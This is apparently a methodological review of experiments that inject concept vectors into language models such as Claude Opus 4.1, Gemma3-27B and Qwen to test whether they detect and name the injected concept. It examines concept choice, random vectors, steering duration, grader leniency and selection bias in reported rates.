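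The average detection rate a study reports depends heavily on which concepts it tests. The researchers split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which gave 242 "success" concepts and 258 "failure" concepts. In a later experiment, the success concepts had an average detection rate of 66.1% and the failure concepts 8.8%. A study that used only success concepts would report a rate more than seven times as high as one that used only failure concepts, even with the same model and steering.

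Choosing words at random reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A gap of 57 points between two groups of similar size implies a standard deviation of at least 29 points across concepts. The average over 50 random words then has a standard error of at least 4 points, however many trials the experimenter runs on each word. Two teams that tested Gemma with different random lists of 50 words could easily get results 5 or 6 points apart.

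The introspection rate varies even more between concepts, because Gemma is also better at naming the concepts it detects easily. When it claimed to detect a concept with a low detection rate, it named the right one 46.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for concepts with detection rates of 90% or more.

### Are longer vectors easier to detect?

Longer concept vectors tended to be detected slightly less often than shorter ones (rank correlation ρ = −0.151), even though they change the model's activations more at a fixed steering strength. Longer vectors also tend to point towards the region of activation space where the undetected concepts lie. After the researchers allowed for this, the correlation became slightly positive (0.161).

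Strength may still matter. Going from a strength of 2 to 4 doubles the length of every injected vector, whereas the standard deviation of the vectors' natural lengths is 21% of their mean. Within that natural range, other differences between concepts matter much more than length.

Random vectors test the effect of size more strictly, because they can be as long as a concept vector without representing a concept. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only once they were as long as a concept vector injected at a strength of 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. A random vector has no concept to name, so the 9% counts any claim of detection, while the 20% for concept vectors counts only trials in which the model also named the concept.

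At a strength of 4, negated concept vectors, which have the same length as the originals, were about as easy to detect as ordinary ones. When Opus 4.1 noticed a random or negated vector, the words it named followed no clear pattern and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up, although the detection itself may have been genuine.

Zou and colleagues tested random vectors on many more trials, with 180,000 injected trials per model. In their task, the model names one of ten positions or answers "none". They gave each random vector the same length as the concept vector it replaced.

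| Model | Right position, concept vectors | Right position, random vectors | Any position, random vectors | Any position, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. The models scored below this on random vectors because they usually answered "none", as they did without an injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models do not respond to every large disturbance, and that their response depends on what the experimenter injects.

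But the comparison favours the concept vectors. For each model, Zou and colleagues screened the English vocabulary and kept the 300 words whose injections the model located most accurately. They did not screen the random vectors, and they chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. The results show that random vectors do much worse than the best concept vectors, but not how they compare with typical ones.

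Random vectors can also be easy to locate in a different task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the base version of OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. Half of the trials used concept vectors and half used random ones. With the vector four times as long as a typical activation and added at layer 0, the model chose the right sentence in 89.6% of all trials. Even if it had been right on every concept trial, it must have been right on at least 79% of the random ones, because

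(100% + 79.2%) / 2 = 89.6%

Guessing would give 11.1%. The task is easier than Zou and colleagues' because the vector covers every word of a sentence instead of a single token, and because the model can't answer "none", so it only has to find the sentence that differs most from the others. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6, overall accuracy fell to 37.7%, low enough that the model could have been guessing on all of the random trials.

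Rubin and colleagues also showed that random vectors leave traces in networks with random, untrained weights. From the activation at a later token, a simple classifier could identify the altered sentence in 31.5% of trials, compared with 11.5% without an injection. So the random vectors that gave poor results in other studies may still have left a trace that the models didn't use when deciding whether to report an injection.

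### Is there a single "say yes" direction?

If direction matters, the simplest explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that makes the model answer "yes". Detection would then have little to do with noticing anything. Let *d* be such a direction, with length 1. The model would report an injection whenever

*v* · *d* > *t*

where *v* is the injected vector and *t* is a threshold.

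*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this on Gemma. The researchers took the average vector of the success concepts, subtracted the average vector of the failure concepts, and used the direction of the result as *d*. They then split each concept vector into two parts:

*v* = (*v* · *d*)*d* + remainder

The part along *d* is the concept's position on the axis that separates the two groups on average, and the remainder is everything else about the concept. The researchers swapped one part at a time with the corresponding part of a random concept from the other group. They could create each mixture by starting from either a success concept or a failure concept, so each mixed row has two results.

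| Part along the axis | Remainder | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 66.1% |
| Failure | Success | 39.0%, 32.8% |
| Success | Failure | 44.4%, 34.2% |
| Failure | Failure | 8.8% |

The part of a vector along the axis and the remainder each seem to account for roughly half of the difference in detection rate between the success and failure groups. Vectors that combine a part from one group with a part from the other all have detection rates between the failure group's (about 8.8%) and the success group's (about 66.1%). If only the part along the axis mattered, each mixture would have about the same rate as the group that part came from.

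The swap shows that this axis isn't enough to explain detection, but the model could still use a different single direction. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection rates in a regression. The remainder mattered even more this time. For the success concepts, swapping the remainder lowered detection from 65.3% to 31.6%, while swapping the part along the regression direction lowered it only to 49.6%. For the failure concepts, swapping the remainder raised detection from 9.2% to 36.0%, while swapping the part along the regression direction raised it only to 17.9%. But 500 concepts are too few to determine a direction in 5,376 dimensions precisely, so the remainder may still have contained part of the true direction, if there is one.

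Another experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing the direction. For pairs of concepts A and B, the researchers injected both A − B and B − A. Without an injection, *v* · *d* is zero and Gemma answers "no", so the threshold *t* must be above zero. If *v* · *d* exceeds *t* for A − B, it is negative for B − A and therefore below *t*. A single "say yes" direction could therefore make the model detect at most one of the two differences.

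Gemma detected the difference between two concept vectors in both directions for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success concepts and 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of failure concepts. A single "yes" direction wouldn't explain this, even with a gradual threshold. If detection depended on one direction, the difference that points away from "yes" should produce even fewer reports than no injection, and Gemma has no false positives with this prompt. Opus 4.1 noticed negated vectors, which is evidence against a single direction in that model for the same reason.

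The contrast between 23.3% and 3.2% is harder to interpret because it could simply mean that differences between success concepts are easier to detect in general. If detecting A − B and detecting B − A were independent events, individual detection rates of about 48% and 18% would produce these figures. The researchers instead take the contrast to mean that Gemma is more sensitive to disturbances in both directions along some axes than along others.

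Detection rises along an S-shaped curve as the injected vector moves from the average failure vector toward the average success vector, as a threshold on a single direction would predict. But it reaches 50% at 1.15 times the distance between them, which is past the average success vector. The model therefore detects the average success vector less than half the time, although it detects individual success concepts 66.1% of the time on average. Averaging 242 vectors cancels most of what is specific to each one, and those specific parts may help the model detect them. The averaged vector is probably also much shorter than a typical concept vector, which could explain some of the difference.

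*Introspection or entropy* raises a different doubt about yes-or-no answers. Across 14 open models, it attributes shifts between "yes" and "no" to the model's confidence in its answer before the injection. That confidence could explain why an injection changes the answers to some questions more than others. It can't explain the spread across Gemma's 500 concepts, because their prompts differed only in the trial number.

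### What does the main axis represent?

The axis between failure and success concepts is almost the same as the main axis along which Gemma's concept vectors differ (cosine similarity 0.97). To interpret this axis, the researchers applied the model's final output step to it. The success end favoured words such as "facts" and "knowledge", while the failure end favoured words such as "confused" and "ambiguous".

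When they measured activations for ordinary prompts, those for prompts about concrete objects, coding and science fell towards the success end of the axis, while those for prompts about abstract concepts, self-correction and the model's own identity fell towards the failure end. The researchers suggest that the axis distinguishes factual content from uncertainty, and that a strongly factual concept stands out more when it appears out of context. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlational. The axis is nearly at right angles to the direction that controls refusals (a cosine of −0.09), so it isn't just a measure of how much a concept discourages the model from refusing.

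How easily a vector can be turned into words predicts Gemma's detection less well than the vector's position on the axis does. The researchers measured how strongly each vector raised the output score of its own concept word. This score had a rank correlation of 0.367 with detection, compared with 0.607 for position on the axis. The largest score for any word in the vocabulary had almost no correlation with detection (0.087). Rotating the failure vectors towards the nearest output word did not make Gemma detect them more often.

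A vector's position on the axis explains 31% of the variance in detection rates across concepts. A regression on the whole concept vector explains 44%, and one on the transcoder features that become active in later layers explains 62%. All the information about the concept in these later features was already in the injected vector and the prompt. The later features probably predict detection better because the layers in between combine that information in ways that a linear regression on the original vector can't reproduce.

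After removing the axis from the success vectors, the researchers found three other directions that each triggered detection whether added or subtracted. These directions run from casual to formal language, from concrete to abstract concepts, and from emotions to careers.

These directions may help explain why random vectors are hard to detect. The main axis accounts for 18.4% of the variation among Gemma's concept vectors after they are rescaled to length 1, so a typical concept vector has a cosine of about 0.4 with it, positive or negative. A random vector in 5,376 dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/√5,376, or about 0.014. A typical concept vector moves the activation about 30 times as far along this axis as a random vector of the same length. A random vector spreads its length over thousands of directions, and Gemma may respond to only a small fraction of them.

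Lindsey had suggested something similar for Claude. Opus 4.1 detects some concepts more than others, so he thought it might detect anomalies only along certain directions or within a limited part of activation space.

### Why attention heads respond more to some concepts

Zou and colleagues found a more specific reason for differences between concepts in the three smaller models they tested. In each model, they identified 32 attention heads, which they call "gate heads", that influence whether the model reports a position at all. These heads are different from the gate features that hold Gemma3-27B at its default "No". Copying the gate heads' outputs from a trial with an injection into one without makes the model report a position more often.

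An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. The better they match, the more information the head takes from that earlier token. If an injection changes a key by Δ*k*, the match with the query *q* changes by an amount proportional to

Δ*k* · *q* = ‖Δ*k*‖ ‖*q*‖ cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the change and the query. A large change at right angles to the query has no effect on the match, while a smaller one that points along the query can have a strong effect.

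The researchers compared 100 concepts that the models located accurately with 100 that they located poorly. Depending on the model, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the accurately located concepts as for the poorly located ones. Its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large, mainly because the change and the query were better aligned. Together, these differences made the change in the match at the relevant token 1.76 to 5.31 times as large.

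In the next step, where the head combines information from different tokens, the two groups of concepts again differed more in alignment than in size. The changes in that information were 1.04 to 1.22 times as large for the accurate group, but their alignment with the head's attention was 1.13 to 3.85 times as strong.

The researchers also removed the five largest components of the injection's effect on each gate head's output. This reduced correct reports almost as much as removing that entire part of the effect, so these components contribute to the answer. But the researchers did not change the alignment itself to see whether a poorly located concept would become easier to locate, so the link between alignment and accuracy remains a correlation.

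It is also unclear whether this explains the spread in Gemma3-27B. Zou and colleagues' task requires the model to use attention to carry information from one of ten positions to the end of the prompt. In Gemma3-27B, the experimenters injected the vector at every token from just before the question onwards, and removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection.

### Are abstract or concrete words easier to detect?

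The kinds of words that models detect best differ between studies. Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of five categories and injected them into Opus 4.1 at a strength of 2. The model did best on abstract nouns, such as "justice", "peace" and "betrayal", and had some success with concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people. Gemma3-27B seems to show the opposite pattern, and *Latent Introspection* found mixed results in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

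| Model | What the study measured | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detecting and naming the concept | Abstract nouns | Not published in words |
| Gemma3-27B | Detecting an injection | Concrete, sensory words such as "garlic", "thunderstorms" and "scorpions" | "Irony", "karma" and "skepticism", but also "pillows", "silk" and "mirrors" |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Identifying the concept | "Programming" and "truth" | "Cats", "bread" and "death" |

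Lindsey's word categories have similar names to those used with Gemma but contain different kinds of words. His concrete nouns are mostly everyday objects, such as hats, pants, ceilings and pencils. They resemble the plain concrete words that Gemma never detected, and "mirrors" is on both lists. Nothing on Lindsey's list is as distinctive as garlic or a scorpion, although it includes "trees", which Gemma detected in 97% of trials. His abstract nouns are mostly values and social ideals, such as duty, liberty and loyalty, which are unlike irony or skepticism. The published results don't rule out the possibility that both models detect vivid objects best, ideals less often and household objects least.

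Lindsey required the model to name the concept, while the pattern in Gemma concerns detection alone. Requiring a name can favour words that the model tends to guess anyway. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama 3.1 405B's. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete on average than the injected concepts. In models like these, lucky guesses would favour concrete words. If Opus 4.1 guesses similarly, lucky guesses can't explain its better results on abstract nouns.

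Bias toward certain answers matters more for the results on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The model identified "programming" in 99.7% of trials when researchers injected it, but also chose it in 43.0% of trials with other concepts. For "truth", the figures were 95.6% and 32.1%. The model identified "love" in only 38.9% of trials when researchers injected it, but this was about eight times the rate in trials with other concepts, compared with about 2.3 times for "programming". By that measure, "love" had a more specific effect than "programming".

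Because Lindsey's baseline words are mostly names of things, the vector for "hats" may be shorter than the vector for "justice". If Lindsey did not rescale his vectors, the injected vectors for abstract nouns would be larger at the same strength, which could help explain why Opus 4.1 did better on them at a strength of 2. This wouldn't explain the results for Gemma, where longer vectors had slightly lower detection rates. Gemma also doesn't seem to have missed abstract words because the injection was too strong, since its reply when "irony" was injected was a coherent denial.

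Opus 4.1 and Gemma had different training data, so they may also respond to different directions. Gemma's main axis may not have a counterpart in Opus 4.1.

Lindsey published his word lists, so anyone could test all five categories on Gemma, using vectors of equal relative strength and scoring detection and identification separately. If Gemma also did best on his abstract nouns, the conflict would come mainly from the choice of words. If it did better on concrete nouns such as "hat" and "pencil", the conflict would more likely come from differences between the models or from the size of the vectors injected into Opus 4.1.

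## Does it matter which tokens are steered, and for how long?

Qwen3-235B claims to detect an injection almost as often when experimenters stop steering before it answers as when they keep steering throughout the answer. But if they add the vector in the second half of the network, stopping early makes the right concept appear in far fewer replies. Some of the correct identifications that studies report under continuous steering therefore come from the vector directly influencing the words of the reply. Other experimenters have steered only an earlier message or a single token.

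| Design | Tokens steered | Is the reply steered? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | From just before "Trial 1" to the end of the reply | Yes, every word |
| *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, third experiment | From just before "Trial 1" to the end of the question | No |
| *Latent Introspection* | The first message and a fixed first reply, but not the question that follows | No |
| Zou and colleagues | One of ten listed tokens | No |

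### How an injection outlasts the steering

At each layer, a model uses the residual stream to compute a key and a value for every token. Attention heads compare the key with later queries, and the value is the information they pass on. Software normally stores the keys and values in a key-value cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token.

If an experimenter injects a vector at some layer while the model reads a token, that token's keys and values change in all the layers above. These changes remain after the injection stops, so every later token can still attend to the altered keys and values.

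The injection layer limits how much an injection can affect later tokens through attention. In Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, an injection at layer 30 can alter keys and values in about 64 layers, compared with about 24 for an injection at layer 70 and about four for one at layer 90.

The number of steered tokens matters less directly. Suppose that the injection changes the value of every steered token by the same amount Δ, and that a later token gives these tokens a share *A* of its attention. If the attention itself stays the same, what the later token takes in changes by

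*A* × Δ

A long steered passage that the model mostly ignores could therefore have less effect than one steered token that it attends to closely.

### Stopping before the answer

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated their main experiment on Qwen3-235B but switched the vector off at the last token of the user's question, leaving roughly twenty steered tokens. They counted how often the injected word itself appeared in the reply, because their automated grader sometimes accepted related words too readily.

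Detection hardly differed between the two designs. At layers 20, 45, 60 and 75, the difference was not statistically significant. At most other layers, continuous steering gave slightly more detection, and at layer 80 it gave slightly less. With 821 concepts and five strengths, each layer had up to 4,105 trials per design, so even a small difference could be statistically significant.

Mentions of the injected concept depended on the layer:

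- At layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference.
- At layer 45, the difference was borderline.
- At layers 50 to 90, the model mentioned the concept significantly less often when steering stopped before the reply.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first decides that there was an injection and then, helped by the continued steering, settles on a concept. Another of their experiments supports this order. In many trials, the first token of the reply showed whether the model had detected an injection. Under continuous steering, Qwen's wrong guesses of the concept appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses appeared after about 15 words with injection at layer 20, and after about 43 words with injection at layer 35. By then, the experimenters had steered more words of the reply than of the question.

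This timing also makes the stable detection rate less surprising. By the time the model produces its first word, the two designs have differed only at the few formatting tokens that open its turn, so an answer given that early can't depend much on later steering, whatever mechanism produces it. The result shows that continued steering isn't needed for detection, but it is weaker evidence that detection and identification use different mechanisms.

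If the injection stops before the model answers, attention has to carry the signal from the question to the place where the model forms its answer. In the Gemma3-27B experiments, the vector was also present at that place, and removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection. Attention might matter much more in Gemma if the experimenters stopped the injection at the end of the question.

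### What this means for identification scores

Under continuous steering, the vector raises the score of its own word at every step of the reply. Even a small push can add up. Suppose that it gives each word of the reply a 1% chance of being the concept. The chance that the concept appears at least once in *n* words is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for a 10-word reply and 39% for a 50-word reply. The identification rate could therefore depend on how long the experimenter lets the model write.

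Lindsey requires the model to claim detection before it mentions the concept, but a model could still correctly notice that something is unusual, write that it detects an injected thought, and then name the concept only because the vector is still pushing it towards that word. The grader would count this as a success, even though the correct name would be no evidence that the model had recognised the concept.

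Qwen's introspection rate under continuous steering was highest at layer 70, but continued steering adds many mentions of the concept at that layer, so the peak might be at an earlier layer without it. The best layers for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma3-27B are at a similar relative depth to Qwen's layers 50 to 90, so continued steering may have raised their introspection rates too. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for either model.

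Lindsey's experiment with unrelated sentences suggests that Claude, at least, can name a concept without this help, because he steered only the tokens of the sentence. A grader matched each answer to one of ten words, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. All the models he tested did well above chance at both naming the concept and repeating the sentence. But the Opus models did much worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

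Turning off the vector stops it from acting directly on the reply, but the keys and values stored while it was on can still steer the model towards the concept. This task asks for a word directly, so the model could name the concept without recognizing that it was injected. Qwen's correct mentions at layers 20 to 40 could have the same explanation.

### Steering only an earlier message

*Latent Introspection* also leaves the question unsteered. The researchers steer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with principal-component vectors while it reads a first message about the experiment and a fixed reply consisting of a pair of brackets. They then remove the vector and ask whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. They begin the model's answer with "The answer is" and measure the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word. The detection rate here is the average of these probabilities,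 not a count of replies.

The text is identical with and without the injection, and the model writes nothing while the vector is active, so it can't work out the answer from odd wording in its own output. The injection can affect its answer only through what remains in the cache.

With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how later tokens can read earlier keys and values and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" with an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only to 0.8%.

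The document may make the model more ready to report an injection, but it also lengthens the steered message from about 90 words to more than 400. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, the blog post that preceded the paper, vgel tried to separate the two effects using the vector for "cat". In one comparison, vgel replaced the document with filler text of the same length. In another, vgel kept the document but told the model that the injection was only between the brackets of its first reply.

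| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Odds of "yes" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.15% | 0.52% | 3.5 |
| With filler text | 0.02% | 4.2% | About 200 |
| With document, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | About 8 |
| With document, right location | 0.76% | 53.1% | About 150 |

vgel concludes that the extra length can't account for the whole improvement, since filler text gave only 4.2%. That is correct for the answers the model would actually give. But the odds suggest that length may have contributed a lot. A model adds up contributions to each token's score before converting the scores to probabilities, so a contribution of a given size multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. On this scale, the injection had about as much effect with filler text as with the document. The main difference is that the document made the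 model readier to say "yes" to begin with.

This explanation is incomplete, because the wrong-location prompt was about as long as the correct one, but the injection multiplied the odds by only about 8. The wording must also affect how much the model uses the injection, perhaps by changing which tokens the model attends to. All of these figures come from a single concept. Nobody appears to have published a test that adds the document but steers only the original 90 words, which would show whether the number of steered tokens matters or just the length of the text.

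The paper's larger comparison of 24 prompts gives mixed evidence about length. It measures accuracy by averaging the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50%. When the prompt described the injection accurately, accuracy was 50% with no document, 70% with the document about introspection, and at most 57% with any other text of similar length. When the prompt asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no document and between 72% and 84% with one, and filler text gave the highest figure. We would expect the second pattern if a longer steered passage helps, but the model could also answer that question correctly because the concept is still active, without noticing an injection.

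The document's effect doesn't carry over to every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% with the document, largely because the model answered "yes" in 97% of cases without an injection. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose from 55% to 88.6%, but other documents worked about as well.

The researchers also checked whether injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with a clear answer, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. That is less than the 39.1-point change on the introspection question with the document, but in several other conditions the probability changed more on these questions than on the introspection question. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability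 of "yes" on the introspection question by 0.24 points on average over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concepts.

### How much of the concept survives in the cache?

To test identification in the same design, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected concept. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to say "love" or "bread" wouldn't produce the right number. They read the answer at layer 62 of 64 because the signal weakens in the final two layers.

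They report the result as mutual information, which measures how far the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Always identifying the right concept among nine equally likely ones would give log₂(9), or 3.17 bits. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits with no document and 1.05 bits with the document about introspection. Gaining 1.05 bits is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine concepts down to four or five (9/2^1.05 ≈ 4.3). The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing the nine down to about three.

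Information about the concept therefore outlasts the steering. Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't show that the model recognises the concept as injected, since the effects of steering could persist unrecognised. *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. Its best prompt for identification supports the objection, because the model's detection was at chance with that prompt. Across all 24 prompts, better detection did tend to go with better identification in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (a correlation of 0.68), but there was no significant relationship in the two larger models.

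### Steering a single token

Zou and colleagues steered only one token in their ten-position task. They scored only the first token of the answer, so, as in the earlier-message design, the model had no steered text of its own to read, and a grader had no free-form reply to interpret.

The experiment used six ways of labelling the positions: digits, letters and number words, each in the usual order and shuffled. The table gives the average over these six formats, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. The steering layer and strength were chosen for each model on separate data.

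| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

Every model did better than the 10% expected from guessing in every format, but accuracy depended heavily on the format even though the injection method stayed the same. Llama found the right position in 72% of trials with ordered digits and only 27% with shuffled number words. Some of the errors must come from turning a position into the right label, so testing only one format could give a very misleading estimate of how well a model locates injections.

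The results without an injection are less precise because each format had only 30 such prompts. In the worst case, Llama with shuffled digits answered "none" on four of them and named a position on the other 26. If it guessed at that rate on injected trials too, it would be right about 9% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 36%, so its answers still contained information about the position, but its claim that there had been an injection was almost no evidence of one.

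When the researchers put the concept word itself into the list without steering, the models picked its position in at most 11% of trials, so they weren't just picking a word that seemed out of place.

The researchers also found that, in each model, much of the information about the altered token's position reaches the answer through one or two attention heads in a later layer, which they call "router heads". An injection makes these heads attend more to the token just after the altered one than to the altered token itself. Presumably that next token has taken in some of the disturbance through attention. When the researchers redirected the router heads towards the token after a different candidate, the models tended to name that candidate instead, though Gemma did so less consistently.

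An injection at the end of the prompt may not need this route. The model computes the first word of its reply at the token just before it, so a vector added there can affect the answer directly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected at the last token of the prompt when they trained models to report injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, reports 85% accuracy with no false positives, compared with about 20% for the best untrained models under Lindsey's longer injections. This result shows that a trained model can report an injection at a single token. Because the models and training differ as well as the number of steered tokens, the comparison doesn't show how often an untrained model would report such a brief injection.

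## How much of a reported rate comes from scoring and from picking the best setting?

Claude Opus 4.1's 20% success rate depends on using its best combination of layer and strength, and on a grader's decisions about which replies count. Other settings or grading decisions could have given a higher or lower rate for the same model. A larger sample would make the rate more precise, but we still wouldn't know whether a "yes" at that setting means the model detected anything.

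### The best of many cells

Lindsey compared the models, each at its best combination of layer and strength. At its best combination, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 10 of 50 trials. The 95% confidence interval for 10 successes in 50 trials is about 11% to 33%, assuming the experimenter chose the combination in advance.

Picking the best cell after seeing the results adds an upward bias, because the highest of many noisy results is usually partly luck. As an illustration, suppose that an experimenter tests 20 independent cells with 50 trials each, and that the true rate is 10% in all of them. Let *F*(*k*) be the chance that one cell has at most *k* successes. The chance that none of the 20 has more than *k* is then

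*F*(*k*)²⁰

which is 0.30 for *k* = 8 and 0.61 for *k* = 9. The best cell would typically show nine successes, or 18%, and in about two sweeps out of five it would show 20% or more. If the experimenter ran that cell again, we would expect a rate of 10%.

This doesn't estimate the bias in Lindsey's result, because his cells probably had different true rates and neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky one. Picking the best cell can't turn a rate near zero into 20%. If all 20 cells had a true rate of 1%, the best would typically show 4%.

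One of Lindsey's follow-up experiments partly checks whether picking the best setting inflated the reported rate. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18%) when the prompt let it talk about any concept. If Lindsey ran this test only at the layer and strength he had already picked, that choice didn't inflate the 18% figure. But the confidence interval runs from about 10% to 31%, so the true rate could still be well below 20%.

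Subtracting the false positive rate, as Lindsey does when he compares models, doesn't remove the bias from picking the best setting. Control trials have no injection layer or strength to pick, so their false positive rate doesn't include this bias, and subtracting it leaves the success rate just as inflated.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also picked layer 37 and a strength of 4 because they gave the highest introspection rate, but with 500 concepts and 100 trials for each, luck can have added very little to that rate. The paper chose its model for performance too. Gemma3-27B did best among open models of similar size, so its 38% detection rate probably overstates what a typical model of that size can do.

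### Choosing on one set of trials and reporting on another

The usual way to avoid inflating the rate by picking the best setting is to choose the setting on one set of trials and measure the rate on another. Zou and colleagues did this for their ten-position task. They tried strengths from 1 to 8 at every layer, which gave between 256 and 384 combinations per model, and ran 1,000 injected trials for each. They then tested the best combination on token lists they had not used for calibration.

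Even with 1,000 trials per setting, a rate of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 300 equally good settings would look 4 or 5 points better than it is. Testing that setting on new data removes the excess.

They also chose their concepts on the calibration data. They tested almost every English word in each model's vocabulary 30 times, kept the best 3,000, tested each of those 300 times, and kept the best 300. Running the final test on separate data corrects for words that got through by luck, but not for the selection of words that really are easy to locate. The final accuracy of 44% to 66% is therefore a fair estimate for words from this pool and probably far too high for an ordinary word. Measuring accuracy on ordinary words would require a test set of randomly chosen words.

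Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used a less demanding remedy in their injection experiments. They ran 500 trials at each combination of layer and strength, then reran the best combination with 250 trials for each concept. They also tried two wordings of the prompt for each task. Their main figure shows results for the wording that reproduced Lindsey's result, and the appendices give the others.

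In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald averaged over several strengths instead of picking one. For Llama 3.1 405B, however, they included only strengths with a peak detection rate of at least 25%, so the model's 31.7% at layer 30 is an average over strengths they already knew to work.

### What happens to incoherent replies?

Lindsey and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* count an incoherent reply as a failure, while Lederman and Mahowald drop it from the total.

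Suppose that a model gives 40 coherent replies in 100 injected trials, and 20 of them claim detection.

| Treatment of the 60 incoherent replies | Calculation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Drop them | 20 / 40 | 50% |

Both figures are correct. An injection leads to a usable report 20% of the time, and the model reports an injection in 50% of the cases where it can still give a coherent answer.

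We can't tell from either figure what the model would have answered in the other 60 trials if the steering had left it coherent. The rate would be 20% if it had said "yes" in none of them and 80% if it had said "yes" in all of them. We can't assume that the coherent replies are typical, because they probably come more often from trials in which the vector had less effect. The 50% could therefore be too low, if larger disturbances are easier to report, or too high, if the vectors that garble a reply are ones the model couldn't have reported anyway.

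Lederman and Mahowald accept a strength if at least 5% of the replies are coherent at every layer. With one trial for each of their 821 concepts, a layer that barely passes has about 41 coherent replies. If half of those claimed detection, the paper would report a rate of 50%, with a standard error of about 8 points, although only 2.5% of all injections had led to a coherent claim. They plot coherence separately, so readers can roughly convert one rate to the other. Readers could calculate both exactly if the paper gave the numbers of coherent "yes", coherent "no" and incoherent replies for each cell.

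### How lenient is the grader?

The studies also use different language models as graders: Claude Sonnet 4 for Lindsey's experiments, GPT-4.1-mini for *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and Claude 3 Haiku for Lederman and Mahowald's. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* warns that systematic biases in its grader could affect all of the paper's analyses.

The grading instructions differ most in what counts as naming the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald tell their grader to be very lenient and accept anything with a similar meaning, such as "cold" for "snow". Unlike in Lindsey's grading, an answer can count as correct whether the claim or the concept comes first.

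A lenient grading rule gives more credit to a model with a favourite guess. Qwen3-235B often guesses "apple", and roughly 27 of the 821 concepts are foods, including "banana", "cherry" and "lemon". If the grader accepted "apple" for all of these, a model that claimed detection in half of its trials and always guessed "apple" would have an introspection rate of about 1.6%. That rate would come entirely from the grading rule, though it is small compared with Qwen's peak of 13.9%.

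Experimenters can avoid using a grader by reading the model's scores for the possible answers, but they still have to decide what counts as detection. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one sentence, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it had detected a thought there, and compared the scores for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 lower than "NO", which makes "YES" about 2% likely if those are the only two answers. They measured accuracy relative to this baseline, so an injection could count as detected if it moved the answer towards "YES" at all.

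At layer 0 and a strength of 5, this adjusted accuracy was 97.3%. But the injection raised "YES" relative to "NO" by only 3.19 on average, which left "YES" 0.77 behind, so in a typical trial the model would have answered "NO". The 97.3% shows that the injection shifted the model toward "YES" very consistently, but it isn't comparable with a rate based on what a model writes.

### Why a low false positive rate is not enough

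A low false positive rate doesn't rule out a bias caused by the injection, because the control trials contain no injection. Suppose a concept vector made a model answer "yes" to every question. In the standard experiment, that model would have a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, the same as a perfect detector.

The problem is that "yes" is right in every trial with a vector and wrong in every trial without one. The table shows all four combinations.

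| | The right answer is "yes" | The right answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **With a vector** | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | Questions that have nothing to do with the injection |
| **Without a vector** | Ordinary questions with a true answer of "yes" | "Do you detect an injected thought?" |

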